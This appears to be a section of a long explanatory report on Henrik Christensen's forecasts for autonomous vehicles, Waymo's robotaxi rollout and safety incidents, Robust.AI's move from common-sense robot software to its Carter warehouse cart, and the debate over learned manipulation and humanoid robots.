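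Christensen did not mention the dishonesty, which certifying the software would not have prevented. Certification also covers only stated requirements, which often omit edge cases such as this accident. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, and a regulator would have found the fault only by asking what the car does when someone is underneath it.

### Ten years away

The Optimist Daily (2017) reported that in December 2016 Christensen predicted driverless cars were "10, 15 years out" and that children born then would never get to drive. Seven years later, at Notre Dame, he said that fully autonomous cars were at least ten years away from everyday use because there were "just too many sort of edge cases". His estimate had moved from 2026–2031 to 2034 or later. He thought self-driving trucks on long stretches of highway would come sooner.

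Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was already carrying passengers in driverless cars when he spoke. Its driverless service in Phoenix had started around 2020, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). Lorinc, writing about California in Western City magazine, reports that Waymo's weekly trips grew from 25,000 in 2024 to almost 300,000 in March 2026. Its rivals Tesla and Zoox were still mostly testing at that point, Muller (2026) wrote for Axios, and Waymo was preparing to open in Christensen's city.

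For the people who take those trips, everyday use came much sooner than he predicted. His prediction was more accurate if he meant a car that anyone can own and take anywhere, since Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) note in *Regulating Robotaxis* that Waymo deploys its vehicles only in fleets. Christensen soon sounded more hopeful. After Waymo announced six more cities, he told Fitzgerald (2025) in *Dr. Henrik Christensen Discusses the Future of the Global Robotics Industry*, "We are finally getting over the hump where this is really happening."

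The safety figures are also good, though the available sources are thin. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a post on a local blog, reports that Waymo has roughly 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a July 2026 headline in Streetsblog California described Waymo as safer than human drivers. Bloomberg was more doubtful in January, answering "We Don't Know" in its headline.

Large services also shorten the time needed to collect evidence for certification. If Waymo's 300,000 weekly trips average five miles (an assumed figure), its cars cover 300 million miles in just under four years. Christensen expected companies to provide guarantees before deploying at scale, but Waymo is producing the evidence through large-scale deployment.

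A low crash rate does not rule out other kinds of failure. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now demand "some sort of proof" that the cars could handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). Koopman's proposal closely resembles Christensen's call for certification and suggests that regulators had let Waymo grow without such proof.

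In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive into closed construction zones on highways, according to Shawn's news digest in *FutureX · Physical AI Daily*. Construction sites had troubled Christensen's carts too. Also in 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and China suspended new licences, according to a Semafor newsletter that a reader quoted under an article by Gunther. A per-car average would hide such fleet-wide failures.

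Waymo's success also supports the case for learning from data. Boris Sofman, who worked there for five years, says in 8VC's *Boris Sofman (Bedrock Robotics) & Malhar Patel (Applied Intuition) Fireside Chat* that Waymo already used deep learning to recognise objects when it decided, in 2019 and 2020, to replace the hand-written rules for the car's behaviour with learning too. He considers this change necessary for driving in San Francisco without a driver. Waymo was giving up rule-based driving at about the time Christensen's group was testing that approach on the mail carts. Sutton would have expected Waymo's change, although it leaves regulators with fewer written rules to inspect.

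### Christensen, Marcus and Brooks

Christensen, Brooks and Marcus all worry about edge cases. Christensen and Brooks both cite an altered stop sign, but Brooks used it to argue that people have to build knowledge into networks, while Christensen used it to argue for certification. At Notre Dame, Christensen spoke of deep learning as an ordinary tool and admitted that he had underestimated it. He put the accuracy of his robotics roadmaps at about 70% and listed deep learning first among the developments they did not predict. Marcus, by contrast, had spent those years arguing that others overestimated it. Christensen's vehicles combined neural networks with conventional programming, which is the hybrid approach Marcus recommended, but Christensen did not present it as a theory of intelligence.

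He and Brooks agree most closely on humanoid robots. In Edwards (2025), in *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*, Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from full-size walking robots and predicts that nobody will certify them to work near people until someone makes a much safer kind. Christensen told VettaFi that nobody in robotics finds the promise of a $30,000 humanoid housekeeper "even remotely credible yet". He would start robots in hotel rooms, which are more alike than homes, then move them to care facilities and only later to homes. (He advises on VettaFi's robotics share indexes, which is a reason for caution about his claim in the same interview that makers of traditional robots are undervalued.)

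In that interview Christensen also said that "robots lack common sense", because they don't know where things go in a particular family's pantry. This is very close to what Robust.AI's founders said in 2019, but he did not mention the company. He also did not mention it at Notre Dame, where his host named only ROBO Global among his companies. A biography on a COSMOS programme student website lists Robust.AI among his companies without connecting it to his opinions. Christensen does not make the connection himself in these later statements, though it is easy to infer, since a cart that can't choose between a worker's "slow" sign and a stop sign seems to need the reasoning software he described to Crowe.

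## What Robust.AI built and how learned robots have fared

Robust.AI does not seem to have sold the reasoning software Christensen described to Crowe, at least not as a product for other companies' robots. Its main product is Carter, a self-driving warehouse cart that workers can also push by hand. By August 2026, customers were using more than 100 of them.

### From a cognitive engine to a cart

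Christensen had hoped for a prototype by the middle of 2020. By then the Covid-19 pandemic had begun, and Winn reports that the founders switched to robots that would disinfect surfaces on their own. The company later dropped the idea. Scientists came to think that the virus spread mainly through the air, which probably removed most of the reason to buy such a robot.

The company still described its original plan in public. In its October 2020 funding announcement, *Robust.AI Raises 22.5 Million*, it promised a platform that would give robots "problem-solving capabilities" for working alongside people in open-ended surroundings. Marcus said in AIwire's report that an approach relying heavily on deep learning "often fails in the real world". Disinfecting may have been a first use for the engine rather than a replacement for it, but that is a guess.

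In June 2022 the company announced two warehouse products: Grace, software for running a fleet of robots, and Carter, a mobile robot that was still only a concept. With Grace, Oitzman (2022) reported in *Robust.AI announces new Grace software suite*, a manager could map a warehouse using a tablet's camera and then set up the robots' work without writing code. The company said in its release, *Robust.AI Unveils Software Suite Grace™ & Hardware Product Carter™* (2022), that it designed its own robot because it had found existing ones slow to build, install and adopt while developing Grace. It began with warehouses, more than 80% of which had no automation.

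### Three chief executives

In the same release, the company named Jules chief executive without mentioning Marcus or giving a reason for the change. Marcus still held the post in October 2020, so he gave it up within the next 20 months. An undated biography, Aspen Digital's *Gary Marcus*, calls him the company's founder and executive chairman, which suggests that he kept a senior role for a time. The company moved away from its general-purpose engine in the same period, but the release gives no evidence that the two changes were connected.

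Christensen was an adviser by May 2025. *Collaborative productivity is within reach* (Jules, 2025), a slide presentation for the logistics company DHL, lists him as "Co-Founder" and "Advisor" among the founding and leadership team. Marcus and Amer are not on the list. An advisory post fits the part-time role Christensen seems to have had from the start, and the slides show he still had a tie to the company five months before the date ScholarLink gives for his departure. The slides contain no details about what he advised on.

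Jules stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chief innovation officer. His successor, Marin Tchakarov, had previously run two warehouse robotics companies, Kindred Systems and Fox Robotics, which were both bought by larger firms. Brooks explained the change to Heater in *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, saying that he and Jules are technical people "at heart" and that the board wanted a chief executive who would spend any free time on customers.

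Brooks also said the whole company was "pivoting" because coding agents, AI programs that write software, had "gotten real". These agents run on large language models, which are built with deep learning. Marcus had based much of the case for Robust.AI on deep learning's weaknesses, though the founders had never refused to use it.

### A hundred carts

The company raised another $20 million in April 2023 in a round led by Prime Movers Lab, according to Wessling (2023) in *Robust.AI brings in $20M to scale robot deliveries*. That brought the total to at least $42.5 million. More investors joined in 2025. DHL became a partner in February 2024 and agreed to a five-year alliance in Mexico in December 2025, according to the company's list of *Press Releases*. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn is its production partner.

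*Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026) gave the figure of more than 100 carts and named DHL Supply Chain, O'Neill Logistics, ShipLab and Saddle Creek as customers. It also claimed that deployments were doubling every six months. At that rate the company would have 1,000 carts in the spring of 2028 and 10,000 at the end of 2029. But fast growth is easier from a small base, and O'Neill's order for 24 carts in July 2026 was equal to almost a quarter of the whole fleet. *Robust.AI Introduces "Crawl, Walk, Run" Automation Model with ShipLab Deployment* (2026) explains that ShipLab began with a pilot, in which Carter carries containers between two kinds of workstation, and will expand only if each stage goes well.

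*Robust.AI Expands Carter's Collaborative Robotics Capabilities to Power Multi-Function Warehouse Automation* (2025) reports that DHL's productivity rose by more than 60% within the first weeks. Jules cited a 50% gain for warehouses that were already efficient and a doubling or tripling for others. These figures come from the company selling the robots, and they measure the combined effect of people, robots and software. A 60% gain means each item takes 37.5% less time. A worker who spends half the shift walking could save that much if the cart did three quarters of the walking. Carter's lights also show workers which container to put an item in, which would save time on any cart. The gains are therefore good evidence that Carter is useful, but they show little about how well it understands its surroundings.

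Brooks told Heater that one informal test of whether a company has really deployed its robots is whether customers call at three in the morning to ask what is going on. Robust.AI had received one such call. The call suggests that people depend on the carts at night, but it does not measure reliability, because it leaves out how many hours the carts had worked and how many faults the workers handled themselves.

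### How Carter works

The 2022 design had 16 cameras and no lidar. Brooks has long said this sets it apart from other warehouse robots, and price is a large part of the reason for omitting lidar, according to *RobustAI and Carter™ featured in TechCrunch*. The software uses the camera images to build a map while locating the cart on it. This would have been difficult when the company started. Brooks (2025) says in his slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, that automatic mapping with cameras reached full maturity in the previous three years.

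A single picture does not directly measure distance, so the software has to compare two views. If two cameras sit a distance B apart, an object at distance Z appears in slightly different places in their images, and the shift in pixels is

shift = f × B / Z

where f is the cameras' focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 500 and B is 10 cm (invented figures). An object 2 metres away shifts by 25 pixels, but one 10 metres away shifts by only 5. If the software underestimates the shift by one pixel, it places the near object 8 cm too far away and the distant one 2.5 metres too far. Neural networks can help to match the two images, and Brooks lists "neural enhanced stereo" among Robust.AI's tools.

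Robust.AI is working with the car-parts maker Aptiv to add radar, which measures distance directly, to the third generation of Carter. This brings the cart closer to Christensen's recommendation to combine sensors with different weaknesses, although there is no sign that he suggested adding radar.

Neural networks running at each camera identify the objects in view and pass on labels and coordinates instead of whole pictures, which leaves the rest of the software much less data to process. An uncompressed colour picture of one million pixels takes up three megabytes, while a list of 20 labelled objects with their positions takes up less than a kilobyte. But that software can't recheck the picture if a label is wrong. It also can't weigh a doubtful label against other evidence, as in Christensen's example of the bed and the couch, unless the network passes on a confidence score.

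Conventional programs can then use this information. Brooks's list includes Kalman filters, which use Bayes' rule to combine a prediction with a measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose the cart has travelled 10 metres, give or take 20 cm, according to its wheels, and 10.5 metres, give or take 10 cm, according to its cameras. The weight is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error, so the filter gives the cameras four times as much weight and estimates 10.4 metres.

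The list also includes programs that plan paths geometrically and "behavior-based systems", in which many simple reactions to the surroundings together produce sensible movement. Brooks developed that method in the 1980s after watching insects, which get by with very small brains. It has little in common with symbolic AI, so the conventional half of Carter's software seems to draw more on Brooks's early robots than on the explicit knowledge about the world that Marcus wanted.

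Grace did include some simple assumptions about how things move. Oitzman reports that it distinguished people from pillars, pallets and forklifts because they move differently. A pallet stays where it is, a forklift moves in fairly regular ways, and a person may do something unexpected. The robot was supposed to predict where a person was walking and change direction in response. These predictions can be crude because a slow cart does not need to predict far ahead. If it takes 2 seconds to stop and misjudges a person's speed by half a metre per second, its estimate of their position will be off by 1 metre. Over the 12 seconds that Christensen wanted at road intersections, the same misjudgement would put the estimate off by 6 metres.

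When the prediction is wrong, a worker can take over. Carter's handlebar senses how hard and in which direction someone is pushing, and the motors help, so a worker can move a loaded cart with one hand. The cart's wheels let it go sideways as well as forwards. Workers can also direct it with gestures or a touch screen, Winn writes. The handlebar makes mistakes easier to correct, though no less frequent. If a cart stops in an aisle, someone can push it aside in a few seconds, whereas a driverless car that stops at an intersection may need a technician.

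Brooks has compared warehouse vehicles to bears, goats and service dogs, apparently to show how much attention each pays to people. Everyone has to keep out of a bear's way. A goat is less dangerous but goes where it likes. A service dog watches the person it works with and adjusts, as Carter is supposed to do.

### The promises of 2019

Little remains of the general-purpose engine that Marcus described to Crowe, since Carter works only in warehouses and factories. Its jobs there include carrying goods, helping workers collect orders and serving as movable sorting shelves. A broader platform, due at the end of 2026, will depend on data from the carts to answer managers' questions about where to put stock or workers.

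The company also reversed its plan to license software to other robot makers. It now sells the robot, does the navigation itself, and leaves most of the gripping to people. The change may have been gradual, since Oitzman called the first Carter a "reference hardware design", meaning a model that other manufacturers can follow.

Robust.AI still uses common-sense reasoning, though in a much more limited form. Expecting a pallet to stay still is common sense as the founders used the term in 2019, and it is about as simple as expecting a stove in a kitchen. But the jobs described for Carter do not require it to work out what an unfamiliar tool is for, which is the sort of understanding Marcus and Davis had in mind.

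Safety around people has survived best and is now the main selling point. The company designed the handlebar, the wheels and the predictions for people who work close to the robot all day. But its announcement of the 100 carts includes no collision or injury figures, which makes the results harder to assess than the design.

Christensen also correctly predicted that the company would eventually build its own datasets. In 2026 Jules said it was creating "the world's most valuable dataset for warehouse robotics", covering building layouts and how workers and robots interact. The boast is impossible to check, but Sutton's argument also supports collecting data on this scale.

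Robust.AI's change of product does not refute the argument for common-sense software, because the pandemic, the cost of research and the ease of selling carts could each explain it. To test the argument, someone would have to run the same robot in unfamiliar buildings with and without the reasoning software and count the failures. Carter's sales do not support the argument either. Warehouses have marked aisles, trained staff and far fewer surprises than homes, so the company has avoided many of the edge cases it set out to handle. Carter does support Marcus's more modest claim that deep learning is one tool among many, since it uses neural networks to recognise things and conventional programs for much of the rest.

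### Towels, returned clothes and humanoids

Robots that handle objects have a harder task than Carter, and some now do things that seemed out of reach a few years ago. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots have learned. In October 2026, two-armed robots from the company Sereact began sorting clothes that customers had returned to the online retailer Zalando, at sites in Germany and Poland. *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026) quotes Sereact's chief executive calling returns "the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics".

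Cloth is a good test of learning from data because nobody could write a rule for every way a crumpled shirt might lie. Success with cloth therefore supports Sutton's view, but it is stronger evidence of dexterity than of common sense. A robot can fold a towel without knowing which cupboard it belongs in, the kind of knowledge Christensen found missing when he talked about the family pantry. A robot at a sorting station also works in the same place every day, even though the clothes change.

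Success rates from many unfamiliar homes would be much better evidence on whether data alone can supply common sense, but they would have to come from many trials. A robot that folds 20 towels in 20 attempts could still have a failure rate of almost 14%, because a robot with that failure rate has a 5% chance of getting through 20 attempts without a mistake. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. Even 300 successes in one kitchen would be weak evidence of how the robot would do in another, so the number of homes matters as much as the number of attempts.

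Long tasks are harder still. To do the laundry, a robot has to find its way around the home, collect the clothes, separate the loads and clean the lint trap. If the job has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics* that it is "not so difficult" to get a robot to do something once for a video, but much harder to make a humanoid reliable when all the rare complications are included.

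In a September 2025 essay, Brooks predicted that investors would lose a lot of money on today's humanoid robots over the next 15 years. *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times feature by Fernholz, gives touch as his main reason. Companies train humanoids largely on pictures and video, and people have no established way to record and store what their fingers feel, as they have for words and images. Brooks therefore expects robots trained on video to remain clumsy. His argument is more about missing data than about deep learning itself, and it doesn't rule out that better data would solve the problem.

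Other researchers have replied that they can add touch sensors or record a robot's internal measurements while a person operates it remotely. It is unclear whether either method will be cheap enough. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replied that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. That seems right, since Carter is valuable without hands, but it weakens the promise that humanoids will do everything a person can. Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, wrote that he disagreed with Brooks's essay, after at least a dozen people had asked him about it.

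The dispute over safety is narrower. Brooks argues that the powerful motors a humanoid needs make it dangerous when it falls. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International told Fernholz that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, especially in homes, where the people around them are untrained. The humanoid maker 1X said that new mechanisms make its home robot, NEO, unusually safe. Brooks and 1X both have a commercial interest in the dispute. Brooks expects the successful robots of the coming decades to have wheels, as Carter does, and several arms.

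He also told Heater that much of the humanoid industry practices "humanoid deployment theater", in which companies count robots as deployed but keep them "off on the side" of the real work. The complaint does not apply to every learned robot. Sereact's machines are sorting real returns for a customer that would notice if they stopped.

NEO may be the closest of these machines to the household robot that Marcus and Davis imagined. 1X offered it for $20,000, but it can do only some tasks on its own. 1X employees operate it remotely for the rest, partly to teach it new ones. A person therefore supplies the common sense when the network lacks it, much as a warehouse worker does by taking hold of Carter's handlebar. But 1X hopes to turn each intervention into training data and eventually do without the person.
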